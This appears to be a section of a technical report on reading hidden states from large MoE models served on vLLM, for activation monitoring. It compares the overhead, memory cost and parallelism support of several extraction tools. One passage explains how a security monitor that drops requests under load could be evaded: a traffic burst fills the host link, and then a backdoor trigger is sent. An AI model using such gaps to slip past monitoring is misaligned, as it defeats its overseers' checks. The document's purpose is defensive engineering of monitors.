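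Expert parallelism can still leave the complete residual stream on one GPU, where a tap can read it. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual combination of expert parallelism with data-parallel attention, in which each request has an owner, the GPU that holds its residual stream. At every MoE layer, the owner sends each token's hidden state to the GPUs that hold the selected experts, then adds the outputs they return to get the complete residual stream again. A tap on the owner after this step works as it does under data-parallel attention alone. A tap on an expert's GPU would capture one expert's input and output for tokens from many different requests.

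| Split | Where the complete residual stream is | Which GPUs capture | What the reader has to rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | On every GPU in the group, after the all-reduce | One per group | Nothing |
| Pipeline | On the stage that runs the layer | One per stage with a tap | Layers from different stages |
| Data-parallel attention | On the GPU that handles the request | All | Records of different requests |
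| Sequence | Divided among GPUs by token | All in the group | Tokens of the same request |
| Expert | On the request's owner, after the outputs return | Every owner | Records of different requests |

The developers of vLLM-Lens say it supports tensor, pipeline, data and expert parallelism, but the package page and the published multi-machine tests list only tensor and pipeline parallelism. A team that serves DeepSeek with data-parallel attention should therefore test activation capture on known prompts before relying on it.

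### What the benchmarks measured

The developers' single-GPU benchmark used OPT-30B, a dense model Meta released in 2022. They generated 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and extracted the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens ran about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction. This is the benchmark's most useful figure for an operator who already uses vLLM.

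In the same test, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models. It was also 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens and 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, both research tools. Most of the advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM itself, since the 20% slowdown and the factor of 8.1 together imply that plain vLLM is about ten times as fast as Transformers.

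The nnsight result may already be out of date. In a provisional test, a development version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens's developers also acknowledge that they tuned it on Isambard, the British computing cluster where they ran the benchmarks, which may have favoured it.

Despite its age, OPT-30B is a reasonable stand-in for the arithmetic of a large MoE model. Its width of 7,168 is the same as DeepSeek-V3's, and it uses about 30 billion parameters per token, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion. Extraction therefore moves the same number of bytes per token and competes with a similar amount of computation. The test used only one GPU, so it leaves out communication between GPUs.

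The developers do not explain the 20% slowdown. Bandwidth is an unlikely cause, since one layer produces so little data. vLLM-Lens uses Python hooks, which Yu and colleagues note can force a server onto slower execution paths, so much of the slowdown may come from losing CUDA graphs or from time spent in Python. If so, the percentage should be higher when decode steps are short and lower during long prefills, but this is inferred from how the hooks work.

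For larger models, the developers timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. Each machine had four H100 GPUs. The last column below shows the total GPU time divided by the number of samples.

| Model | Parameters | Machines | GPUs used | Time (min:s) | GPU-seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120B | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 1.3 |
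| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5 | 745B | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 18.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1T | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 11.5 |

The three largest models ran with one pipeline stage per machine and tensor parallelism across each machine's four GPUs. These runs are good evidence that the capture works on a trillion-parameter model spread over several machines. A research team could easily afford them, since the Kimi-K2.5 run used about 1.2 GPU-hours. But the developers did not time the large models without extraction, so the overhead is unknown. They also do not report how many tokens the samples contained, so the throughput can't be compared with that of other servers.

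In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) used another tensor-parallel system to log every layer of dense models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four RTX A6000 GPUs. Their software stores the outputs of attention, the feed-forward block and the whole layer for each generated token. When the answer is complete, it converts the stored states into word predictions in one batch. They report up to 41 times the throughput of an older tool, but that tool reran the model for each layer. They, too, did not compare their system with the same server with logging turned off.

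The figures from Desai and colleagues should also be read with caution. The caption of the throughput summary still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured ones. The text gives 75 seconds for a run of 1,500 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B, while a table gives 61.3 seconds. They also say in one place that the older tool ran on one GPU, and in another that it ran on four.

The memory calculation is still useful because it follows directly from the model's dimensions. For 1,500 tokens of the 70B model, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one type of activation takes 1.97 GB and all three take 5.9 GB. That is manageable for one research prompt, but on a server with 100 requests of this length in progress, storing just the residual stream from every layer of Kimi K2 until each answer finished would take up to 131 GB, nearly the whole memory of an H200.

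### Wide expert parallelism

Operators with heavy traffic often spread one model's experts over many machines, which vLLM's developers call wide expert parallelism. In December 2025, vLLM reported that a cluster of H200s serving DeepSeek sustained 2,200 tokens per second per GPU, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. The headline figure does not separate prefill from decode.

At 2,200 tokens per second, reading one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would produce about 32 MB per second on each GPU. Reading all 61 layers would produce about 1.9 GB per second, or 3% of the capacity of a 64 GB/s link to the host. Any serious slowdown is therefore more likely to come from timing than from bandwidth.

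Each MoE layer needs two exchanges between GPUs: dispatch, which takes each token's hidden state from its owner to the selected experts, and combine, which brings their outputs back. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so a forward pass contains 116 exchanges. Liu and colleagues give the traffic between machines as

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2\,b\,d\,L\,m$$

where $b$ is the number of bytes per value, $d$ is the width, $L$ is the number of MoE layers and $m$ is the average number of other machines that each token has to reach. With 16-bit values and four machines, a token that reaches all three of the others generates about 5 MB of traffic. That is 348 times as much as a tap at one layer reads. Sending the hidden states from all 61 layers over the same network would add about 18%.

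Much of that 18% would be repetition. Liu and colleagues compared the inputs to different MoE layers using cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors that point in the same direction and 0% for unrelated ones. In DeepSeek-V3, the average was 94% for neighbouring MoE layers, 78% for layers four apart and 62% for layers eight apart. Reading only every fourth layer would cut the data by about three quarters and might lose little of what the layers have in common. However, an anomaly score might depend on what changes between layers, and these averages come from ordinary text.

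The exchanges leave GPUs idle. Citing measurements by Perplexity, an AI search company, Liu and colleagues report that dispatch and combine take up about 60% of each layer's time when DeepSeek-V3 runs on 128 GPUs. Overlapping communication with computation reduces this to 32%. vLLM overlaps them by splitting each batch into two microbatches. After the first microbatch's tokens are sent to the experts, the GPU processes the second while the first one's data is in transit. The two alternate in this way through the layers.

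On a server that overlaps two microbatches, a tap runs twice per layer, each time with part of the batch. vLLM also wraps the records of the forward pass in an extra object that coordinates the two microbatches. vLLM-Lens uses those records to match rows with requests, so a team should repeat its tests of the matching with overlap turned on. Overlapping is meant to fill the time when a GPU would otherwise be waiting, so a well-tuned server has less idle time for a monitor to use, though some of the extraction work could still fit into what remains.

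Users notice small changes in how GPUs exchange data. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), engineers serving the MoE model GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs cut decode time per output token by 4% by replacing only the software that carries out dispatch and combine.

### One slow GPU

There appears to be no published measurement of how much extraction slows a server under wide expert parallelism. The settings listed for vLLM-Lens's multi-machine tests include only tensor and pipeline parallelism. Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib to support expert parallelism as well, but their multi-GPU test used tensor parallelism and a dense model. The way GPUs wait for one another suggests a risk that neither set of tests would reveal.

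According to vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, the expert layers on all GPUs have to synchronise during every forward pass. Even a GPU with no requests runs an empty pass so that the others can complete their exchanges. vLLM warns that a single prefill request can delay the whole group. AMD's *DP Attention and TBO for DeepSeek-V4 on MI355X* describes a similar problem, in which GPUs generating answers have to pause and run a dummy prefill when another GPU starts a real one. Without expert parallelism, data-parallel copies of a model don't have to wait for each other, and in the server that AWS's *Data Parallelism (DP)* describes, they never do.

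Extraction could cause the same kind of delay. If copying hidden states holds up one GPU before an exchange, every GPU that needs its tokens has to wait, including those with no monitored requests. As a simple model, let $t_i$ be the time that GPU $i$ normally needs to reach the exchange and $d_i$ the delay that extraction adds. The exchange can finish only after

$$T = \max_i\,(t_i + d_i)$$

If extraction delays every GPU by the same 0.1 milliseconds, $T$ rises by 0.1 milliseconds however many GPUs there are. Irregular delays are worse, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one slow GPU in any pass. Such a delay might occur when a staging buffer fills or the CPU is busy compressing earlier data.

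Suppose that each GPU independently has a 1% chance of a 10-millisecond pause at the tapped layer, and that a decode pass normally takes 40 milliseconds. If $p$ is the chance for one GPU, the chance that at least one of $N$ GPUs pauses is $1-(1-p)^N$. These are assumed values, chosen to show how the effect grows:

| GPUs in the group | Passes with at least one pause | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
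| 1 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 64 | 47% | 12% |
| 320 | 96% | 24% |

The largest group has as many GPUs as DeepSeek's decode units. A benchmark on one GPU would show only the 0.25% loss, not the 24% loss. Tapping more layers can also make the group wait longer. When only one layer is tapped, pauses on different GPUs in the same pass overlap because they happen at about the same time. If many layers are tapped, one GPU may pause at layer 10 and another at layer 40, so the whole group waits twice.

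The model probably overstates the slowdown on a real server. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so many GPUs already spend time waiting for the busiest one, and a short pause on a GPU that would have waited anyway adds no delay. Overlapped microbatches can also hide some pauses. vLLM can move and copy experts to even out the load, which shortens the waiting and leaves less room to absorb a delay from extraction. Pauses may also share a cause, such as a burst of traffic, and pauses that occur on many GPUs in the same pass delay the group less often than independent ones would.

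An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the work at the tap short and constant. A linear probe on the GPU works well because it takes nearly the same time in every pass of a given size. If whole hidden states have to leave the GPU, staging them as Goodfire did keeps most of the wait out of the forward pass.

To measure how much the waiting matters, the team could compare three runs with the same traffic: extraction off, on for every GPU, and on for only one GPU. If extracting from one GPU slows the group almost as much as extracting from all of them, most of the overhead comes from GPUs waiting for each other. The team should record the slowest 1% of passes as well as the average, because an occasional long pause may barely change the average but still interrupt every answer in progress.

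## DMI-Lib's measurements of slowdown under live requests

Goodfire published its server's speed only with extraction turned on. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured speed with and without extraction when they released DMI-Lib in May 2026. Their system copies hidden states off the GPU while CUDA graphs keep running. They also tested several tools that prevent the use of CUDA graphs or make the GPU wait, including ordinary PyTorch hooks.

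### Why an ordinary hook slows a server

PyTorch, the library that most open models run on, lets a user attach a Python hook to any layer. In a simple extraction tool, the hook copies the layer's output to host memory.

Without hooks, the CPU queues kernels (single GPU operations) before the GPU needs them. Each hook makes the CPU stop and run Python code, and the queue may empty in the meantime. If the hook also waits for its copy to finish (a synchronous copy), the CPU launches no kernels during the wait, so the GPU has no work queued when the copy ends.

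Since Python hooks don't run during a CUDA graph replay, the server also has to use eager execution, in which the CPU launches every kernel separately. Each launch takes several microseconds, so if a decode step has 400 kernels at 5 microseconds each, launches alone take 2 milliseconds. An unmonitored vLLM server in the Maryland tests took only 4.5 milliseconds for a whole decode step of Qwen3-4B, a small dense model.

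Breakable CUDA graphs, which leave gaps where Python can run, keep part of the speedup. LMSYS found that prefill ran at 1.70 times the eager speed with a breakable graph and 1.93 times with an unbroken one, so the gaps reduced speed by about 12%. The loss can be larger, as Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found in *OrigaMI*. EasySteer, a tool for altering hidden states, lost up to 39% of its throughput when it ran Python between graph segments.

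### A copy inside the recorded graph

DMI-Lib replaces the Python function with a GPU operation that copies the hidden state to a ring buffer in GPU memory. The server records this operation along with the rest of the forward pass, so it runs on every replay. Each tap requires two lines of model code.

*CoRun* (2026) explains that a replay requires its memory addresses to remain valid. A tap therefore can't request new memory on each pass. DMI-Lib allocates the ring once and advances its write position after each copy, so the same recorded operation writes to a new part of the ring each time.

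The copied activations have no request labels. Before each pass, the CPU queues information about which taps will run and which tokens are in the batch. When a copy finishes, the GPU publishes a 64-byte record of the data's starting location and length. A CPU thread looks for these records, moves the data to the host in batches, and pairs each record with the next entry in the queue. This pairing is correct only while the records and queue entries stay in the same order. The data then goes through pinned memory to storage, much as in Goodfire's pipeline.

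A disabled tap in DMI-Lib adds nothing to the recorded graph, but the user has to choose the taps before a run begins. OrigaMI, a monitoring system built on vLLM at the Technion in Israel, can switch its monitors on and off within microseconds by enabling or disabling their operations in the recorded graph. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM to make the same change took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones.

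### Offline batches

Yu and colleagues first ran batches of 500 requests through Hugging Face Transformers on an 80 GB H100. The requests came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations, and the models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. In one set of tests, they read the hidden state after every layer, the final normalised state and the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token). In another, they read seven values per layer, up to 280 in all. The baseline was Transformers without extraction.

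| Tool | Overhead with one hook per layer | Overhead with seven hooks per layer |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% (mean 1.9%) | 0.4–6.8% (mean 3.6%) |
| Transformers, rewritten generation loop | 20.0–42.5% (mean 29.1%) | Cannot read these values |
| PyTorch hooks | No range given | 34.0–59.8% (mean 46.9%) |
| NNsight | 21.4–57.2% (mean 39.1%) | 54.1–71.2% (mean 62.3%) |

*DMI*, the project's repository page, charts these tests as throughput relative to the baseline, so the percentages appear to be losses of throughput. A 50% loss of throughput means the work takes twice as long.

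DMI-Lib's lowest overhead is smaller with seven hooks per layer than with one, so differences of a percentage point between runs probably mean little. The comparison between tools is much more reliable. However, Transformers is slower than vLLM, so the same fixed delay causes a smaller percentage slowdown in Transformers. The vLLM results are therefore more useful to an operator.

Extraction also reduces the number of requests that fit on the GPU. With a 2 GB ring, the largest batch for Qwen3-14B fell from 124 to 116 when PyTorch's compiler optimised the model, and from 183 to 180 in eager mode. The headline claim that DMI-Lib preserves 98% of the maximum batch size is based on the eager-mode result, and the compiled figure is 93.5%. Each compiled step also took 3.7% longer. If that delay applies at the largest batch sizes, the smaller batch and slower steps together reduce peak throughput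 by about 10%.

### Requests arriving one by one

For the live tests, Yu and colleagues sent requests to a vLLM server at random intervals for 30 seconds at a time, at average rates from 1 to 256 requests per second. Every tool had to copy the hidden states from all layers to host memory. The researchers measured the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for an answer to begin, and the time per output token after that.

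DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token on all three models at rates up to 16 requests per second. On Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The time to first token stayed close to the baseline. The paper summarises the overhead as about 6% under moderate load.

At 16 requests per second, the average conversation lengths in the two datasets imply about 10,000 to 12,000 tokens per second. Llama-3.1-8B produces 262 KB of hidden states per token across its 32 layers, so DMI-Lib was moving about 3 GB per second, roughly a twentieth of the nominal capacity of the GPU's link to the host. This part of the test therefore measures the slowdown from extraction when the link has plenty of spare bandwidth.

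TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, has a debug interface that can output internal values. With it turned on, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per output token at one request per second, compared with 4.5 milliseconds on vLLM without extraction. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to synchronous copies at every step. But the two measurements used different engines, so the difference doesn't isolate the debug interface's overhead.

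The slowest tool was vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM. At one request per second, its median time to first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for the baseline. Yu and colleagues describe this as 10 to 15 times slower, but by these ranges the model with the 34-millisecond baseline slowed by a factor of at most 7.4. The time per output token was five to eight times the baseline. The version they tested made a synchronous copy at every hook and prevented CUDA graph replay.

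### IBM's figures and the new version of vLLM Hook

IBM's own test of the early version gave a very different result. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that a request to IBM's Granite 3.1 8B model took 1.060 seconds on plain vLLM and 1.072 seconds, about 1% longer, with the plugin checking for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the input).

The two tests read different amounts of data. IBM's detector reads attention data from selected heads, while the Maryland group copied the hidden states from every layer. IBM's *vLLM Hook*, the plugin's description page, also distinguishes capturing only the last token from capturing all of them, and says the delay for last-token capture does not grow with the prompt. A monitor that scores only the end of each prompt might therefore have an overhead closer to IBM's figure. One that scores every token, including the generated ones, has to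 keep capturing activations throughout the answer.

Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that version 1 of the plugin records its capture operations in vLLM's CUDA graphs by default and writes to buffers at fixed addresses. PyTorch hooks remain available but run only in eager mode. The default method avoids the loss of graph replay that Yu and colleagues identified, so their figures for the old version should not be used to judge the new one.

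It is less clear whether the copies to the host still make the server wait. Ko and colleagues write that capture adds "only a small decoding overhead" but give no measurements. An operator who wants to use version 1 should repeat the Maryland test with every layer tapped, and then with only the layers the monitor needs.

### Which part of the hook causes the delay

In an ablation, the developers removed part of DMI-Lib and measured it again, which helps to distinguish the slowdown caused by losing optimised execution from that caused by copying. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on Transformers with 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. The figures below are the extra time per step compared with Transformers without extraction.

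| Method | Keeps optimised execution | Overlaps copying with computation | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Yes | Yes | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| DMI-Lib without GPU staging | No | Yes | 21.63% | 63.67% |
| Transformers' built-in output | Mostly | No | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | No | No | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Without GPU staging, DMI-Lib falls back on Python functions. Computation then accounts for 97.8% of the added time in prefill and 94.7% in decode. Decode slows down more because its kernels are short, so the GPU spends a larger share of each step waiting for the CPU to launch them.

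Transformers' built-in output, by contrast, hardly interferes with the computation, but the next step can't start until the hidden states have been copied. The prefill step processes 8,192 tokens and produces about 940 MB of hidden states, while a decode step processes 64 tokens and produces about 7 MB. Waiting for the copy therefore more than doubles prefill time but adds only 11.3% to decode time.

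These results suggest that a prefill-only job, like Goodfire's, gains most from copying activations in the background, and that a live monitor that scores answers as the model writes them also needs the recorded graph.

About two thirds of DMI-Lib's 5.05% decode overhead came from copying data to the host. Yu and colleagues measured the last of ten decode steps and included the time to finish copying its data. On a busy server, some of that copying would overlap with the next step.

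DMI-Lib's slowdown also depends on the load. In a later test by its developers, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, DMI-Lib slowed the prefill of Qwen3-4B by 14.0% with one request at a time, but by only 2.7% with 32. Small batches have less computation to hide the extra work, so a lightly used server may lose a larger percentage of its speed than a busy one.

### When the link to the host is full

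Background copying works only while the link to the host can keep up. Suppose that one forward pass normally takes time $t$ and produces $D$ bytes of extracted data, and that the link carries $B$ bytes per second. If $D/B$ is less than $t$, the copy can finish while the GPU computes. If it is greater, the ring eventually fills and each pass takes about as long as its copy:

$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{D}{Bt} - 1$$

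A larger ring delays this point but leaves the long-run speed unchanged.

Yu and colleagues tested overload by running only prefill, which produces data fastest. A small set of taps stayed within the link's capacity and slowed the server by 12.9% to 31.6%. With all 325 taps enabled, the slowdown was 575% to 726%, depending on the size of the ring. With PyTorch hooks it was 807%, so DMI-Lib loses most of its advantage once the link is full.

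The 325 taps included attention patterns, which record how strongly each token attends to every earlier one. The size of these patterns grows with the square of the prompt length. Reading only the residual stream produces far less data, but a team could still approach the limit by reading every layer of Kimi K2 on a fast prefill server.

When the link is overloaded, DMI-Lib can either keep all the data and let the model slow down (the completeness policy) or stop observing some of the requests (the best-effort policy). Before each copy, the GPU reads a list of which requests to keep observing, so the list can change between passes without a new recording. In one overload test, observing fewer requests cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%.

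A 692% overhead means that a pass took 7.9 times as long as usual. With the overhead cut to 55.8%, the model still ran at about two thirds of its normal speed. If the transfer was the only limit, that cut required dropping about four fifths of the data, and eliminating the overhead would have required dropping about seven eighths.

Dropping requests leaves gaps in what a security monitor observes. If it observes a random fifth of requests, a request containing the hidden trigger has an 80% chance of going unobserved. Over ten such requests, the monitor has an 89% chance of observing at least one, but by then the model may already have acted on several others.

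DMI-Lib's built-in rules are not random, which could make the gaps easier to exploit. One rule drops the newest requests in the batch, because older ones will probably finish sooner and leave complete records. But a new request is usually still in prefill, so the monitor may miss the prompt that contains the trigger. An attacker could send a burst of traffic to fill the link and then send the trigger. The other rule gives priority to requests that match a pattern the operator chooses, which helps little if the operator doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

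If a monitor has to cover everything, its operator should therefore try reading fewer layers or computing the scores on the GPU before letting it drop requests. If it still has to drop some, it should record which tokens it missed, so that the operator can run those conversations through the model again or at least avoid treating unscored requests as safe.

### Taps that change the model's output

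Reading a value can slightly alter the computation that follows. Compilers often fuse several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in 32-bit precision without writing them to the GPU's main memory. Reading a value between two fused operations forces the kernel to write it to main memory, usually in the less precise bfloat16 format, and then read it back.

For example, an intermediate value of 1.003 rounds to 1 in bfloat16, because the next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.008. If the following operation subtracts 1, the result is 0.003 with the fused kernel and 0 with the tap in place.

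Yu and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM by comparing the model's output with and without each tap. In bfloat16, taps on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, changed the output. The output was bitwise identical, meaning that every bit matched, with taps on:

- the attention values and the output of attention
- the input, intermediate values and output of the feed-forward block
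- the final normalised state and the logits

At 32-bit precision, none of the taps that could be reached changed the output, including those on the residual stream. The fast attention kernels never write attention scores to memory, so these scores could not be read.

Servers rarely run large models entirely in 32-bit precision, so a team should repeat the comparison at the precision it uses. It should also test the residual stream separately, because compilers often fuse the addition at the end of a block with the normalisation that follows. Blum and colleagues found that the text generated with OrigaMI's monitors matched plain vLLM's token for token. This is a weaker test, because the logits can change slightly without changing which token has the highest score.

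The issue may matter more in an MoE model. If the experts ranked eighth and ninth have almost equal router scores, a rounding difference can swap them and send the token through a different expert. To avoid mistaking such changes for anomalies, the team should collect its sample of ordinary traffic with the same taps that the live monitor will use.

### From small dense models to a large MoE

All the models in the DMI-Lib paper are dense and have at most 14 billion parameters. The live tests used vLLM, but the test of tensor parallelism used offline batches on Transformers. No published result covers DMI-Lib on a live server with a model split across several GPUs, or on an MoE model of any size.

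The transfer results should carry over fairly well. They depend on how much data the model produces relative to the computation that hides the copying. The table below gives estimates of this ratio based on the models' published dimensions, assuming the tool reads the hidden state after every layer in 16-bit precision.

| Model | Hidden states per token | Parameters used per token | Bytes per million parameters used |
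|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 184 KB | 4.0B | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 262 KB | 8.0B | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 410 KB | 14.8B | 28 |
| Kimi K2 | 874 KB | 32.6B | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 874 KB | 37B | 24 |

By this measure, the two MoE models put no more load on the link than the models Yu and colleagues tested. A large MoE also runs on many GPUs, each with its own link to a host.

The slowdown from losing CUDA graphs is harder to predict. *TaxBreak* (2026) explains that MoE models give the CPU more work because they add routing, synchronisation and many small kernels that depend on one another. Ordinary hooks could therefore cause longer delays than in a dense model. But a decode step also takes longer on a trillion-parameter model, so the delay might still be a smaller percentage of the step. The 63.67% figure from a 1.7-billion-parameter model shows that losing CUDA graphs can slow inference substantially,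 but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for Kimi K2.

OrigaMI provides some evidence from larger models. Blum and colleagues tested nine monitoring and steering methods on vLLM with CUDA graphs turned on. Their models included Mixtral 8x7B, a small MoE, split across two A100 GPUs, and a 123-billion-parameter dense model split across eight. The methods reduced throughput by 1.84% on average, and a probe on one layer was among those that reduced it least. On Llama-3.1-8B, altering the hidden state at one layer added 1.2% to the time between tokens with OrigaMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens.

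DMI-Lib's measurements are the closest published match to running a live MoE monitor, though OrigaMI copies less data because it computes scores on the GPU and sends only a few bytes per request to the host. An anomaly score that needs large matrix multiplications could slow the server far more than reading the activations does. Running a sparse autoencoder at one layer raised the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running one at each of five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%.

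Results from the two systems make an overhead of a few percent plausible for a single tap with a simple score on a large MoE under tensor parallelism. The estimate is less certain under expert parallelism, where one delayed GPU can hold up all the others. DMI-Lib keeps separate buffers on each GPU and doesn't coordinate them during a pass. Under the completeness policy, a GPU whose ring buffer is filling up empties it before starting the next pass, and the rest of the group would have to wait at the next exchange. Under the best-effort policy, GPUs in different pipeline stages might drop different requests, so the monitor could receive layer 20 of one conversation and layer 50 of another.

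According to its repository page, DMI-Lib is a research preview that supports only the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families, so a team serving DeepSeek or Kimi would need to add the taps to the model code itself. Operators using the vLLM version must turn off the cache of compiled code, which probably makes restarts slower. DMI-Lib's scheduler gives the server's own traffic priority on the link, and the developers plan to extend it to more multi-GPU layouts and more ways of moving the KV cache. Until they do, an operator who moves the KV cache to host memory should measure extraction while those transfers are running.

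## vLLM's built-in extraction and the storage of hidden states

Since version 0.18, vLLM has been able to export hidden states without a plugin or any change to the model's code. Its developers added the feature to help train draft models, the small models that guess a large model's next tokens in speculative decoding. Many draft models take hidden states from several layers of the large model as input, so vLLM already had code to move those states, and a monitor can use the same code.

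### Draft models and the hidden states they need

In speculative decoding, the draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, so one fetch of the weights can yield several tokens. Suppose the draft model proposes three tokens. The large model processes them together with the last token of the answer so far and computes its own choice of next token at each position. If its choice matches the first proposal but not the second, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the large model's choice and discards the third. The pass has produced two tokens instead of one. AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework* explains that this procedure leaves the distribution of the large model's output unchanged. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, puts the speedup at up to two to five times, depending on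 the method, with the largest gains at small batch sizes.

Draft models predict more accurately when they can use the large model's hidden states. EAGLE-3, a widely used design, takes hidden states from three layers. *Kimi-K3 DSpark*, the model card of a draft model for Kimi K3, lists five layers (7, 31, 47, 63 and 87). An operator who runs such a draft model already collects these hidden states during prefill and decode, and a monitor could read them too.

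The monitor would have to ignore the hidden states of rejected proposals. In the example above, the pass produced four hidden states at each tapped layer, but two belonged to tokens that never appeared in the answer. The Kimi K3 draft model proposes up to seven tokens per step, so each pass processes up to eight tokens per request. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, an average step added 2.87 tokens to the answer. A tap that copied every hidden state before the check finished would therefore export about 2.8 hidden states per tapped layer for each token in the answer.

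### A dummy draft model that only stores its input

Most vLLM servers never need to export hidden states, so Schmitt-Ulms and the other developers wanted to avoid slowing those servers down. They built the feature almost entirely from existing parts:

1. When starting the server, the operator selects extraction as the speculative decoding method and lists the layers to read.
2. During each forward pass, vLLM sends the hidden states from those layers to the draft model, as it would for EAGLE-3. Here the draft model is a dummy with no weights and a single attention layer that stores its input without computing anything.
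3. The dummy writes the hidden states into its own KV cache. It then returns the token that the large model has just chosen as its "proposal", so the check always succeeds.
4. A KV connector, the component that vLLM normally uses to move KV caches off the GPU, saves the hidden states to a file. The response to the client includes the file's path.

The cache is a good place for hidden states because each one, like the attention data, belongs to a single token and depends on the text before it. vLLM divides its cache into blocks and assigns more of them to a request as the text grows. The same system now allocates memory for the hidden states, tracks which request they belong to, and keeps each block until the connector has finished copying it. Goodfire had to write much of this bookkeeping itself.

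Schmitt-Ulms uses Qwen3-8B, a dense model with a width of 4,096, to show why the server writes hidden states to a file instead of putting them in the response. Four layers of hidden states for an 8,192-token prompt take up 268 MB (8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 bytes). The same number of layers from Kimi K2 would take up 470 MB for that prompt.

In vLLM's source code, the extraction step combines the hidden states from the chosen layers into one array, copies them to a fixed buffer, and then writes them to the cache. For 8,192 tokens and five layers of Kimi K2, these three copies read and write about 3.5 GB in total, which would take an H200 less than a millisecond. The fixed buffer needs about 600 MB of GPU memory, and the cache may need far more.

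### Competition for cache memory

Kimi K2's attention compresses its data to 576 values per token in each layer. Over 61 layers at two bytes per value, this takes 70,272 bytes per token, which agrees with the 70 KB implied by vLLM's log of a Kimi K2 Thinking server. Five taps at 14,336 bytes each add 71,680 bytes, so storing them slightly more than doubles the memory per token. This would reduce the capacity of the server in that log from 715,072 tokens to about 354,000.

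Qwen3-8B makes the same feature look much cheaper. Its attention data is not compressed in this way and takes 147,456 bytes per token, more than twice as much as Kimi K2's, while its hidden states are narrower. These estimates use the models' published dimensions:

| Model and taps | KV cache per token | Hidden states per token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 taps | 147 KB | 33 KB | 22% |
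| Kimi K2, 1 tap | 70 KB | 14 KB | 20% |
| Kimi K2, 3 taps | 70 KB | 43 KB | 61% |
| Kimi K2, 5 taps | 70 KB | 72 KB | 102% |
| Kimi K2, 61 taps | 70 KB | 874 KB | 1,244% |

The 22% for Qwen3-8B applies only to a server with one GPU. Tensor parallelism over four GPUs divides its attention heads, so each GPU holds a quarter of the KV cache. The size of the buffer in vLLM's code suggests that each GPU still stores the hidden states at full width. If so, the extra memory on each GPU rises to 89%. Kimi K2's percentages don't change, because under tensor parallelism every GPU holds a full copy of the compressed cache.

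Hidden states reduce the number of requests that fit in a batch when the server is busy, though on a quiet server they may only fill memory that would otherwise be empty. If long conversations fill the cache and fetching weights limits decoding speed, halving the batch could nearly halve the server's throughput. This loss would not appear in a benchmark with a small fixed batch.

Much of this memory holds hidden states that the server has already exported. Baseten's *Live draft model training for speculative decoding* describes an extraction system whose buffers grow with the number of tokens in one forward pass, not with the length of the conversation. Hidden states from five layers of Kimi K2 would take 9.4 GB if the server kept them for a whole conversation of 131,072 tokens, but 0.59 GB if it buffered only one pass of 8,192 tokens. A probe that runs on the GPU would reduce the storage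 further.

### Tokens that skip the forward pass

Prefix caching reuses the KV cache for repeated text, so the model computes new hidden states only for the tokens that aren't cached. If 200 new tokens follow a cached system prompt of 10,000 tokens, a monitor gets new hidden states for only about 2% of the tokens.

Schmitt-Ulms lists prefix caching among the features vLLM's design supports. Since the hidden states are in the same kind of cache as the attention data, the server can keep both for a reused prompt and export the hidden states again without recomputing them. But with five taps on Kimi K2, a cache of a given size holds half as many tokens as it would without them. Some prompts that would have stayed in the cache will no longer fit, and the server will have to process them again if they are reused.

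Many operators also move older KV caches to host memory, a disk or another machine, and bring them back when a conversation resumes. These caches alone don't hold enough information to reconstruct the hidden states. In Kimi K2, for example, the cache stores only 576 numbers for a layer's input of 7,168.

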